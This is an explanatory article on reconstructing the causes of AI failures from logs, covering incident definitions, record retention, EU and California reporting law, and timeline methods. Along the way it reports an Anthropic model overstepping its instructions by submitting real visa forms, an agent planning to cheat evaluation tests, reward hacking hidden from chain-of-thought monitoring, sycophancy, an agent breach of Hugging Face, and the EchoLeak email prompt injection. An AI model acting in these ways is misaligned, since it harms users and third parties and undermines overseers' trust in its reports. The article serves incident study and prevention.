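# Reconstructing the causes of AI system failures from operational logs

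## What an investigation of a failed AI system has to establish

An investigation of a failed AI system has to establish what the system did and why. Investigators rely mostly on records the system wrote while it was running. AI systems now help to approve loans, triage patients and moderate speech, and some book, buy and send things on a user's behalf, so a failure can be anything from a bad answer to an unauthorised payment.

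*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in October 2026, in which one of its models went beyond its instructions during a test. The model's task was to complete a practice version of an official US form. That version would not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's live website and submitted it. The department received 20 unfinished visa applications from the model this way in May and August, and processed none of them.

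Whoever investigates such a case has five questions to answer:

1. What happened, and in what order?
2. Where did events depart from what should have happened?
3. Which of those departures mattered?
4. What caused them?
5. What would prevent a repeat?

The answers build on one another. In the visa case, the practice form failed to load, and the model found the real one and submitted it. The forms were incomplete, but sending them to a live website plainly matters more. It is harder to say why the model went there. The test may have given the model access to too much of the web, the instructions may never have ruled out the real site, or training may have favoured finishing a task over finishing it in the right place. Each explanation calls for a different repair, and the investigation is meant to identify the right one. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, a survey of the field by Sidhu,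 Scholefield and colleagues (2026), gives the prevention of future incidents as the main goal of incident analysis.

### Terms

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or acted outside its authorisation. Published definitions differ, and many are narrower; Sidhu and colleagues compare several. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, while the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, counts only harm that has occurred. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. California's law on advanced AI models, SB 53, also lists mostly grave harms, but it covers some cases in which a model deceives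 its developer to get around controls, even if no harm follows.

The 20 visa applications do not clearly fall under any of the EU's headings. An investigator still has good reason to look at them, since a near miss can reveal the same weakness as a disaster with much less harm. Other high-risk industries collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues find no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

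The provider is the organisation that develops and supplies the AI system or model. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use, and it usually holds the operational logs. A bank that runs a customer assistant on another company's model is a deployer, while a company that builds a model and runs its own chatbot on it is both provider and deployer. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools such as search, code or payment services.

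A log is a record that a system writes automatically, entry by entry, as it runs. A transcript records one agent run in order, with the inputs, the model's written reasoning if someone kept it, and the tool calls and their results. One run can appear in many logs because each system involved, such as a payment service or a database, writes its own.

### Monitoring, reporting and blame

Organisations use monitoring to notice when something has gone wrong. Much of it is automatic, with filters and classifiers that screen a system's inputs and outputs, but it misses a good deal. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of incidents in generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the cases. An investigation begins after someone has noticed a failure, and it holds many of the same records to a stricter standard. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026),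 in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, require findings that can withstand a challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute. Investigators must therefore show that nobody has altered the records and document who has handled them, which engineers seldom need to do when they are only restoring a service.

An incident often has to be reported before anyone knows its cause. The EU AI Act sets a deadline of 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days otherwise. The European Commission's reporting template therefore calls for only the likely cause at first and the definitive cause in a final report. Hoefer writes that the White House's new AI task force responded to the visa disclosure by saying that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and that it then put an official in charge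 of designing a process for doing so.

Reporting an AI incident does not guarantee an investigation. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, gives an example from 2026, when OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Californian officials said the breach fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation. The investigations that took place were voluntary and limited in scope.

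Legal blame is a separate question from cause. If investigators establish that an agent obeyed an instruction that a stranger had planted in a web page, they have found a cause. They must still determine whether the provider should have trained the agent to ignore such text, whether the deployer should have kept the agent away from the page, or whether the stranger alone is liable. Those answers depend on duties, contracts and statutes, which are not in the logs. In practice, the same evidence often helps answer both questions.

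### Where the methods come from

The idea that an accident has a chain of causes comes from transport and industrial safety. Aviation investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts causes into four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, the preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. Investigators can then trace a pilot's slip back to a training programme or a management decision.

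In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed a pedestrian, and the US National Transportation Safety Board investigated. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 pieces of evidence about the AI system, drawn from the public case file. It classifies 26 of them as governance and quality assurance, such as operator training, fatigue policy and emergency-braking procedures. The other four are records of the system in use, such as sensor data and the system's readings of what was in front of the car. The list includes neither the trained model nor its training data.

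Digital forensics, the discipline that recovers evidence from computers and phones, supplies the rules for acquiring, authenticating and analysing records. It also brings courtroom standards for its methods. American courts consider whether a forensic procedure has been tested, has a known error rate, has been published and peer reviewed, and is generally accepted by the relevant scientists. Software engineering adds the post-mortem, a written review in which the people who run a service work out why it went down and what to change.

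Baggili and Behzadan (2019), in *Founding The Domain of AI Forensics*, proposed making AI forensics a discipline of its own, and presented the idea at an AI safety workshop in 2020. They defined AI forensics as the scientific and legal tools, techniques and protocols for extracting, collecting, analysing and reporting digital evidence about failures in AI-enabled systems. Under their proposal, an investigator asks what sequence of events and conditions led to the failure, whether malice was involved, who is responsible, whether anyone could have prevented the failure, and where it took place. Their slides separate the technical purposes (prevention and debugging) from the legal ones (liability, responsibility and crime), though their list of questions includes responsibility. The list has no separate question about what the system should have done, which is one of the harder things to establish.

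The discipline did not develop as they had hoped. Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe the years since as fragmented, with researchers working on one type of system or one technique at a time and making different assumptions about how much of the system an investigator can access.

### What changes when the failing part was learned from data

An investigator who finds the cause of a failure in conventional software can usually point to a faulty line of code, which a programmer can then change. An AI model also has code, but most of it only describes how to combine an input with the model's parameters, a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted to fit data. The model's behaviour comes from these numbers taken together, so there may be no faulty line to find.

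In April 2025, an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o made the model flatter its users and agree with them excessively. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. The company's best hypothesis was that several changes to the model's training, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the behavior together.

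This difficulty applies to the model, but not to the ordinary software around it that checks inputs, assembles prompts, calls tools and filters outputs. Investigators can look for a fault there in the usual way. Staeves and colleagues paired each question an investigator might ask with the kinds of evidence that could answer it, and judged whether existing techniques could do the analysis. They found that established techniques are enough to determine which actions an AI system performed, but that linking those actions to what the user typed requires new ones. Investigators are therefore fairly well equipped to show what an agent did, but poorly equipped to show why. The classification rests on the researchers' own reading of the literature, but the GPT-4o case fits it well.

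An input may also cause a failure once and never again. Language models usually choose each next piece of text partly at random. The documents that a system looks up may have changed since the incident, and the provider may have updated the model or started routing requests to a different one. Ordinary software also has intermittent faults, but variation is part of a language model's normal operation. A correct answer when an engineer reruns the logged input therefore does not show that the failure never happened or that its cause lay elsewhere.

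Investigators also have to consider that a model may have caused harm without being attacked, while working just as its makers built it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun list this possibility alongside attacks that might explain a harmful output, such as poisoned training data or malicious instructions hidden in a document. Harm of this kind is hard to tell apart from a malfunction because there is no complete statement of what a learned system ought to do.

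### Three kinds of factor

Ezell and colleagues borrow the idea of a causal chain from accident investigation and divide the possible causes of an agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are properties of the agent that stay the same between uses: its training data and feedback, the learning methods, the system prompt (instructions that a developer attaches to every conversation), and the surrounding code, or scaffolding. In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations.

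Contextual factors are specific to the particular task, tools and information. Ezell and colleagues imagine a customer-support agent that bases its advice on a shopper's order history. The service that supplies the history limits how many requests the agent can make, and whenever the agent hits the limit, it gives generic advice instead.

Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent carried out the task, whether in observing, understanding, deciding or acting. For example, a coding assistant adding subscription payments to a website might misunderstand what a subscription involves and write no code to bill customers again the next month. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe visible flaws in output or behaviour, without claiming that agents think as people do.

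Cognitive errors are the most immediate causes of an incident, but they arise from system and contextual factors. An investigation that stops at "the agent misread the request" is therefore incomplete, because something in the training or the situation made the misreading likely. System and contextual factors can be hard to separate. When training has rewarded the wrong thing, for example, a developer might redesign the reward or describe the task better. Ezell and colleagues advise putting the factor in whichever category best helps suggest a remedy.

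The framework's worked example is EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft's 365 Copilot assistant and that Microsoft has since fixed. An email with hidden instructions could lead the assistant to reveal confidential data. One system factor was that the scaffolding neither caught the malicious input nor stopped the harmful output. The context was an inbox that outsiders could send text to and the assistant could read. The public accounts don't establish the cognitive error. Copilot may have failed to tell the hidden instructions from its user's requests, or it may have identified them as malicious and complied anyway. The framework produces hypotheses, and investigators need activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools to test them.

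### The state of incident analysis

Sidhu and colleagues judge that incident analysis, which includes finding patterns across many cases and forecasting new incidents, "remains nascent in AI safety". Causal analysis is among the areas where a little work exists. For reconstructing single incidents, they cite the framework of Ezell and colleagues and a 2024 demonstration by Simon Mylius, who used language models to infer candidate causes from incident reports. The newer proposals are largely untried. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their workflow a first scaffold that nobody has yet evaluated across a body of real investigations, and Staeves and colleagues tested their model only on the Uber crash.

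Outsiders rarely see the evidence of why an AI system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) contrasted AI with aviation, where mandatory reports include analytical findings, and tried to infer technical causes from the public record. They labelled 41 incidents, about 12% of the AI Incident Database at the time, with each system's goal, its technology and the likely causes of its failure. They could mark only 49% of the labels as known and marked the rest as potential. News reports nearly always reveal what a system was for, so the share of known labels was probably lower for causes alone.

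## What the logs record, who holds them and how long they are kept

Most records of an AI failure are private. The deployer, the provider and outside services each keep some of them for their own purposes. An investigator has to know which records exist, what each can be used to prove, who holds it and how soon the holder will delete it.

### Kinds of record

Ezell and colleagues divide the information that investigators need into activity logs (every input and output of the agent and its components), system documentation and access, and information about tools. They match each item to the system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors in their framework. The table condenses their list, and they mark the items in its last two rows as useful mainly for reconstructing an incident.

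| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompts | Yes | | |
| Logs from the scaffolding | Yes | | |
| System documentation, change logs and artefacts | Yes | | |
| User prompts | | Yes | |
| External information, such as web pages | | Yes | |
| Tool records, such as version, permissions, state and errors | | Yes | |
| Model's reasoning text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
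| Model's responses and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Timestamps, identifiers and other metadata | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Model version, random seed and temperature | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access to the model and system | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Few records bear directly on cognitive errors. If nobody kept the reasoning text, the main evidence left is what the agent wrote and did. The table rates each record separately, but investigators often need two together, so an empty cell is not a reason to discard a record. For example, to show that an agent misread a request, investigators compare the user's prompt with the agent's next actions, even though the prompt has no mark in the last column.

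Prompts show what the user asked for and which standing instructions applied, but not how the model interpreted them. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for a three-sentence summary with a request for a concise one, which people can reasonably read in different ways. If an agent answers the second request with a full page, an investigator cannot tell from the log whether it disobeyed. Instructions can also conflict. A car dealership might set up its agent as a salesman, and a customer might then ask it to research something unrelated. The log would contain both instructions, but an investigator would need the provider's priority rules to determine which one the agent should have followed.

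Retrieved documents are the web pages, emails and files that the agent read during the run. The log should include their text as well as their addresses, because a page may have changed since the run. If a document contains a planted instruction and the agent switches to following it immediately after reading the document, that sequence is strong evidence that the document caused the switch. Proving it would require a further test, such as replaying the run without the document.

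An entry for a tool call shows what the agent sent to a service and what came back, but not what happened inside the service. Ezell and colleagues therefore want developers to record the state of the tool before, during and after the call, such as the contents of a shopping cart. They also want a record of how the agent gained access, since it may have used the user's login, the developer's, or an account it created itself. An agent that operates a browser may log only snapshots of the screen, which might not reveal whether the user agreed to a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

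The model version and sampling settings identify the system that ran. The settings include temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, and the random seed, the number the software uses to generate that randomness. The settings rarely explain a failure on their own, but investigators need them and the version to run the system again under the same conditions. Investigators can also use the version to check whether several reports concern the same system.

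A change log lists updates to the training data, feedback, learning methods and surrounding code. It narrows the search when a failure begins just after an update. The timing alone does not prove that the update caused the failure, and it helps less when a provider makes several changes at once, as OpenAI did before GPT-4o began to flatter its users.

Some deployers require a person to approve certain actions. An approval entry usually proves that someone using a particular account agreed at a particular time. Investigators need other evidence to establish whether the reviewer saw the relevant facts or had the authority to refuse. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisational chart does not demonstrate human oversight. They need a named reviewer with defined authority, a trigger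 for intervention, an escalation route, and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Sidhu and colleagues would also preserve documents about safeguards, accepted risks and design changes after launch. These can reveal a management decision behind the failure, which a system log would not normally contain.

Banks, email services and other outside companies keep records that are good evidence of an agent's effects, because neither the agent nor its deployer controls them. A bank can confirm that a payment went through, but it sees only a valid request from an authorised account, so its records don't show why the agent made the payment.

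### Chain of thought as evidence

The chain of thought can help identify all three kinds of cause, because it may contain a false assumption, a misread instruction or an explicit plan. Ezell and colleagues cite an example from Baker and colleagues (2025), in which one of OpenAI's agents planned in its chain of thought to cheat during an evaluation by skipping the unit tests, which are small automatic checks that code has to pass. A record of actions would have shown that the agent skipped the tests, but it might not have shown whether it did so deliberately or by mistake.

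A logged chain of thought is weaker evidence of a failure's cause than it looks. A model generates its reasoning in the same way as the rest of its output, and the stated reasoning does not always match what produced the answer. Ezell and colleagues cite Turpin and colleagues (2023) for this limitation. For example, if an agent pays a fraudulent invoice after reading an email with hidden instructions, its chain of thought might discuss the invoice and never mention the email.

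Training can make this worse. Baker and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its work is marked. They found that strong pressure on the chain of thought, such as a penalty for reasoning about reward hacking, can lead a model to hide undesirable behaviour. If a model was trained this way, a chain of thought that shows no misbehaviour is weaker evidence that none occurred. An investigator therefore needs to know how the provider treated the reasoning text during training, which only the provider's documentation is likely to show.

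A stated plan is good evidence when the agent's later actions match it, because two records then support the same explanation. A missing plan, or no mention of a suspect document, is much weaker evidence. Investigators can use the chain of thought to decide which explanations to test first, but they should not rule one out just because the model never wrote it down.

### Who holds the records

The deployer knows the business context, such as its refund rules or lending policy. It can look up the customer's account, and it usually wrote the instructions for the task. The provider has the training records, the change logs and the model itself, and it may withhold the chain of thought from its customers. Users also have some of the evidence, including the permissions they granted, their account settings and the software on their machines. The machine itself is part of the evidence in cases like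 one from 2024 that Ezell and colleagues mention, in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left it unusable.

Sidhu and colleagues note that signs of an incident can be spread across partner companies, cloud providers and the makers of applications built on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. Deployers may be unable to monitor everything users give the model. Agents that rely on stored memories or work with other agents are even harder to trace, because existing memory systems may not record enough for an investigation.

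The evidence needed to find a cause may be split among several companies, as in this invented example. A travel agency's AI agent books a hotel room. The hotel's system accepts the booking but replies too slowly, so the agent receives a timeout error and books again, this time successfully. The customer pays for two rooms. The agency's log has one failed booking and one successful one, while the hotel's has two valid bookings from an authorised account. The model provider's records show that the model retried after an error, which it has done more readily since an update the week before. Each company can check its own records and conclude that its system worked. To find the cause, someone has to match the failed request in the agency's log to the first booking in the hotel's, and learn from the provider what the update changed.

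A single system's log reveals less about the cause of a failure when several AI systems act on each other. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, criticise the European Commission's draft guidance on incident reports for assuming that a single system causes an incident. They point to Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms reacted to one another and prices rose without explicit coordination. Each algorithm's log might show only an ordinary response to a competitor's price. They also cite simulations of shared resources, such as a fishery, in which interactions between language models sped up depletion until the whole system collapsed. Here too, the transcript of any one model might contain no obvious error.

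Combining the records is partly a practical problem. A user who complains to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which lets the company find the matching logs, but outside investigators have no equivalent way to find them. Ezell and colleagues found no dedicated, secure infrastructure for sharing detailed incident data between organisations. They recommend including redacted logs in the initial incident report and providing fuller records on request. For severe cases, they recommend that providers give investigators secure access to the model, on site or through a special interface.

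### Failures that people notice first

Investigators can use only the records that still exist when someone notices the failure, and automatic monitors miss many failures of AI services. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, collected hundreds of thousands of incidents from Microsoft's generative-AI services between June 2020 and February 2024, and an equal number from its other cloud services. People reported 38.3% of the incidents in the generative-AI services, the figure Sidhu and colleagues cite, but only 13.7% of those in the other services.

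Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the services being new, with 45.9% still in development or preview. Microsoft had also adapted many of the monitors from tools designed for other kinds of service. For every 100 incidents that monitors caught, there were about 26 distinct monitors in generative-AI services, compared with 74 in other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for generative-AI services, compared with 3.8% for other services.

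Bad answers are especially hard for monitors to detect because the service can return them without any technical error. Users often report these cases. Invalid output, which includes poor responses and content filters that blocked acceptable material or let through material they should have blocked, accounted for 14.5% of the serious incidents that the researchers examined in depth. The operational log of such a case may contain only successful requests. The user's complaint is then the first sign of a failure, and investigators should preserve it with the logs.

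Bad output can also originate outside the model. Chen and colleagues report that faulty graphics processors can make a model produce gibberish, and that the same symptom may come from a wrong setting, a code defect or misuse. They traced 27.2% of the serious incidents to infrastructure and 24.5% to configuration. An investigator who has the full transcript but no hardware or configuration logs could easily mistake a hardware fault for a model fault.

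These proportions may not carry over to agents. The data come from one company and stop in early 2024, and most of the serious incidents were slow services or failed deployments rather than systems taking wrong actions. The study is stronger evidence that monitoring has blind spots than it is of their size today.

### How long to keep the records

Providers' default retention periods can be short. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers zero data retention, under which they stored nothing by default. A complaint can easily arrive more than 30 days after the incident. The visa applications that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 dated from May and August, so a company that deleted its logs after a month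 could not have reviewed the logs of the first of them.

Privacy is a good reason to keep less. Transcripts can contain names, addresses, medical questions and trade secrets, often from people who never expected anyone else to read them. A large store of transcripts is also a target for thieves. Companies can replace names with codes or combine records before storing them, but Sidhu and colleagues point to research on attacks that undo such protection. Storage also costs money, and uncertainty about liability gives some organisations a less admirable reason to keep little.

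Investigators want more records kept because nobody knows at the time which run will matter. They need the complete inputs to reconstruct a failure, since a redacted prompt may lack the detail that triggered it. They also need deployers to keep transcripts that monitors did not flag, both to check how the agent usually handled the same request and to find the failures that the monitors missed.

Ezell and colleagues propose that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it when an incident needs further investigation. They would allow longer storage from the start in riskier settings, such as when an agent helps with financial decisions or can spend from a user's account. This seems a reasonable compromise, but it would keep some of the most sensitive records longest, so it depends on strict limits on who can read them. A full investigation may be impossible for customers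 with zero retention, and the researchers suggest restricting who qualifies for zero retention.

### Duties under the law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs covered by Article 12 for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. This duty is in Article 19, and Article 26 places a similar one on deployers. Other EU or national law, especially data protection law, can change the six-month minimum. High-risk systems include those for certain uses in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, as well as some regulated products and their safety components. An ordinary shopping assistant would probably not qualify.

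Each organisation has to keep only the logs under its control. If the travel agency's booking agent counted as high-risk, the agency would not have to preserve the provider's internal records, and the hotel would have no duty under these articles because it is neither provider nor deployer. The law sets a minimum for each holder's logs, but these articles do not require anyone to assemble the full set.

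Article 73 sets deadlines of 2, 10 or 15 days for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. The first report may be incomplete, after which the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider first, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the deployer instead.

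The Digital Omnibus, a law of July 2026 that amends the Act, postponed the logging duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed high-risk uses and from 2 August 2028 to regulated products and their safety components, according to the official text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Systems already in service by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

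The starting date for Article 73 is less clear. In September 2025 the European Commission expected it to apply from August 2026, and the Omnibus gives no new date for it. But Latvia's central bank, in *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, gives the later 2027 and 2028 dates for incident reporting too. The later dates make sense because Article 73 concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until then.

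Article 55 sets a separate rule for general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category for the most capable models. Their providers must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover those reports. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, which Ezell and colleagues quote, committed companies to report the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable" and to analyse the root cause. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. By late November 2026 the Commission had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

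California's SB 53 gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Sidhu and colleagues note that New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of a critical safety incident.

Paragraph 6 of the EU's Article 73 also protects the evidence by requiring a provider to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. Engineers have strong reasons to alter a failing system quickly. Chen and colleagues found that engineers at Microsoft resolved 15.2% of the serious generative-AI incidents by rolling back to an earlier version and another 22.4% with improvised fixes, often before anyone had established the cause.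 The paragraph restricts changes made as part of an investigation, but it is less clear whether it covers emergency repairs. These can destroy the same evidence, so engineers should save the logs, the settings and a copy of the running version first.

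## Building a timeline from several logs

Once investigators have secured the records, they combine the events from all sources into one timeline and note how uncertain each time is. The order of events matters because a cause has to come before its effect. The order is easy to get wrong because each system timestamps its entries with its own clock, and the clocks rarely agree exactly.

### An invented refund case

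In this invented case, an online shop uses an AI agent to handle refund requests. The agent calls other systems through a tool gateway, software that passes on each request and logs it. One morning the agent pays a customer €1,840 for an order that the shop has already refunded. The table merges the logs from the gateway and the payment service and sorts the entries by their recorded times.

| Recorded time | Clock | Event |
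|---|---|---|
| 10:00:05 | Gateway | Customer claims a refund |
| 10:00:40 | Gateway | Agent reads an order record that is 26 hours old and does not show the earlier refund |
| 10:00:50 | Payment service | Payment service pays €1,840 |
| 10:01:10 | Gateway | Agent retrieves version 6 of the refund policy |
| 10:01:55 | Gateway | Agent orders a payment of €1,840 |
| 10:02:03 | Gateway | Confirmation of the payment arrives |

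A mistake overnight had restored version 6 of the policy, which the shop had withdrawn a month earlier. Version 6 lets the agent pay up to €2,000 without approval, while version 7, which should have been in force, sets the limit at €200. The old policy is an obvious possible cause of the payment. However, the merged table puts the payment 20 seconds before the agent reads the policy, so an investigator who relied on the table would conclude that the policy played no part. The table also puts the payment 65 seconds before the agent's order for it. If both entries concern the same payment, at least one of the clocks must be wrong.

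### From log entries to events

Investigators begin by copying each log, and they work only on the copies. They record who made each copy, when, and from which system, and compute a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. They should also compare each system's clock with a reliable reference immediately, because an engineer may later reset the clock and erase the difference. The U.S. Forest Service's *Accident Investigation Guide* (2005) tells investigators to note any disturbance of an accident site and any steps taken to secure it. For an AI system, the disturbances to note are restarts, rollbacks and changed settings. For example, if the shop's staff restored version 7 as soon as they learned of the customer's second refund, the investigators need to know when.

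Next, the investigator turns log entries into events by rewriting them as plain statements, each with one actor and one action. The payment service's entry, which might consist of an amount, an account number, a status code and a time, becomes "the payment service paid €1,840". An actor can be a person or an object, such as a database or payment service. The training provider OSHAcademy recommends writing each event on a card, with details of the source on the back if needed, and treats the word "and" as a clue that a card describes several events. "The agent checked the order and approved the refund" would need two cards. Separating them makes it easier to see that the gateway logged the check, while the approval is only inferred from the payment order. The source details should include the file, the line and the original wording so that someone else can find the entry.

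Several systems may log the same event, and investigators match their entries by shared identifiers. In the refund case, the agent's order, the payment service's entry and the confirmation all carry the same payment reference. Without it, an investigator might have to match them by amount and approximate time, but another customer could have received €1,840 that morning, and a clock may be wrong by a minute. An order number is also less reliable than a payment reference, because an agent that retries a failed request sends the same order number twice.

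The timeline should separate what a log records from what investigators infer. The gateway recorded that the agent retrieved version 6 of the policy. Investigators infer that the agent relied on version 6 when it decided to pay, which is likely but not recorded. The timeline should also keep the recorded time, 10:00:50, in one column and put the corrected time in another with the reason for the correction, so that anyone who later finds a mistake in the correction can undo it.

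The timeline should also show gaps, because readers tend to assume that nothing happened between two consecutive entries. The gateway log has no entries for the 45 seconds between the policy retrieval and the payment order. It covers only tool calls, so the model may have been writing out its reasoning, in which case the agent's transcript could fill the gap. Until someone checks, the timeline should mark those 45 seconds as unexplained.

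### Ordering events when the clocks disagree

Computer scientists have a way to order events without relying on clocks. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered separate processes that communicate by sending messages. A process can be any part of a system with its own sequence of events, such as the gateway or the payment service. Real clocks, he points out in a remark that the mathematics magazine Plus quotes, "may not be perfectly accurate or perfectly synchronised". He therefore defined a relation, "happened before", by three rules:

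1. If two events belong to the same process, the one that occurred first happened before the other.
2. The sending of a message happened before its receipt.
3. If A happened before B, and B happened before C, then A happened before C.

These rules settle the main question in the refund case. The gateway's log shows the agent retrieving the policy and then ordering the payment, so by the first rule the retrieval happened before the order. The order was a message to the payment service, which could not act on it before receiving it, so the order happened before the payment. By the third rule, the retrieval therefore happened before the payment. This conclusion doesn't depend on comparing the two clocks, so the 10:00:50 timestamp in the payment service's log cannot overturn it.

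Investigators can use the same constraint to estimate the clock error. The payment must fall between the agent's order at 10:01:55 and the confirmation at 10:02:03. The payment service logged it at 10:00:50, so its clock was between 65 and 73 seconds behind the gateway's. This calculation treats the logged seconds as exact. Lamport notes that an event "at 3:15" is one that occurred after the clock read 3:15 and before it read 3:16, and a log that drops fractions of a second is imprecise in the same way. Allowing for that would widen the range by up to a second at each end. The corrected timeline should give the payment time as "between 10:01:55 and 10:02:03", because the evidence doesn't support a more precise time.

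The correction can also help place other entries from the payment service. Suppose its log also contained a fraud warning about the customer at 10:00:45. The corrected time would lie between 10:01:50 and 10:01:58. The warning came before the payment, because the same service logged it first, but it could have come before or after the agent's order at 10:01:55. Lamport's relation is a partial ordering, so it can leave pairs of events like this one unordered.

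Lamport's paper also gives a way to put every event into a single sequence. Each process keeps a counter, or logical clock, which it increases with every event and includes in every message. This helps engineers who need all their machines to act on requests in the same order. But when no chain of messages links two events, the sequence may not match the order in which they occurred. An investigator should treat the order of such events as unknown unless other evidence establishes it.

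More exchanges between the same two systems can narrow the range of possible clock errors. If another payment that morning put the error between 70 and 80 seconds, only an error of 70 to 73 seconds would fit both payments. If the two ranges did not overlap, the error must have changed between the payments, or someone must have linked the wrong entries. Clocks drift and administrators reset them, so a correction based on a payment at ten o'clock may not fit an entry from the previous afternoon.

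The calculation gives the difference between the two clocks, but not which one is right. That is enough to put the policy before the payment, but investigators would need an outside reference to compare either clock with, say, the time on a customer's phone. The "happened before" relation covers only the messages investigators know about. If a manager had approved the refund by telephone, no log would contain the link. An event that happened before another may or may not have influenced it. The customer's claim, the outdated order record and the old policy all came before the payment, and investigators cannot tell from the order of events alone which of them caused it.

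### A row for each actor

A single list makes it hard to see what different actors were doing at the same time. Hendrick and Benner (1987), in *Investigating Accidents with STEP*, solved this problem with a chart that gives each actor a row. STEP stands for sequentially timed events plotting. The investigator places each actor's events in that actor's row, along a time axis that all the rows share. Human Reliability's *Incident Investigation* compares the rows to swimming lanes. According to the handbook chapter *Event and Causal Factors Charts*, the basic idea of such charts probably came from Benner and others at the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

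The refund case looks like this in STEP form, with all times by the gateway's clock:

| Actor | 10:00:05 | 10:00:40 | 10:01:10 | 10:01:55 | 10:01:55 to 10:02:03 | 10:02:03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Claims a refund | | | | | |
| Agent | | Requests the order record | Requests the refund policy | Orders a payment of €1,840 | | Receives the confirmation |
| Order database | | Returns a record 26 hours old | | | | |
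| Policy store | | | Returns version 6 | | | |
| Payment service | | | | | Pays €1,840 | |

An investigator can read along a row to look for missing actions by one actor, or down a column to check the order of events between actors. Absent actors are also easier to notice. No shop employee has a row, because under version 6 nobody had to approve a payment of €1,840. Whether that absence counts as a departure depends on the baseline, the account of what should have happened.

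The chart covers only the two minutes around the payment. To explain the payment, an investigator would trace the policy store's row back to the mistake that restored version 6 overnight, and the order database's row back to its last update. OSHAcademy recommends tracing backward in this way because it is more likely to reveal contributing events.

*Sequentially Timed Events Plotting (STEP) method* (Ghasemi, Zarei and Yazdi, 2024) explains that investigators using STEP also mark safety problems on the chart, and applies the method to an explosion at a hydrocarbon loading station. It is less clear that STEP leads to better findings than other methods. *Investigating Investigation Methodologies* (Benner, 2003) states that earlier comparisons of investigation methods had used inconsistent criteria and left the methods' relative merits unresolved.

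### The Tempe crash

The NTSB had an unusually full set of records for the fatal Uber crash of 2018. On the evening of 18 March, Uber's experimental software was driving a modified Volvo through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 mph, with an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The car was travelling at about 39 mph when it hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk.

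Early judgements about Uber's fatal self-driving car crash relied on video. IEEE Spectrum's *Video of Uber Self-Driving Car's Fatal Crash Raises More Questions* reported that the local police chief had cautiously speculated from the footage that neither a human nor an automated driver could have avoided the crash.

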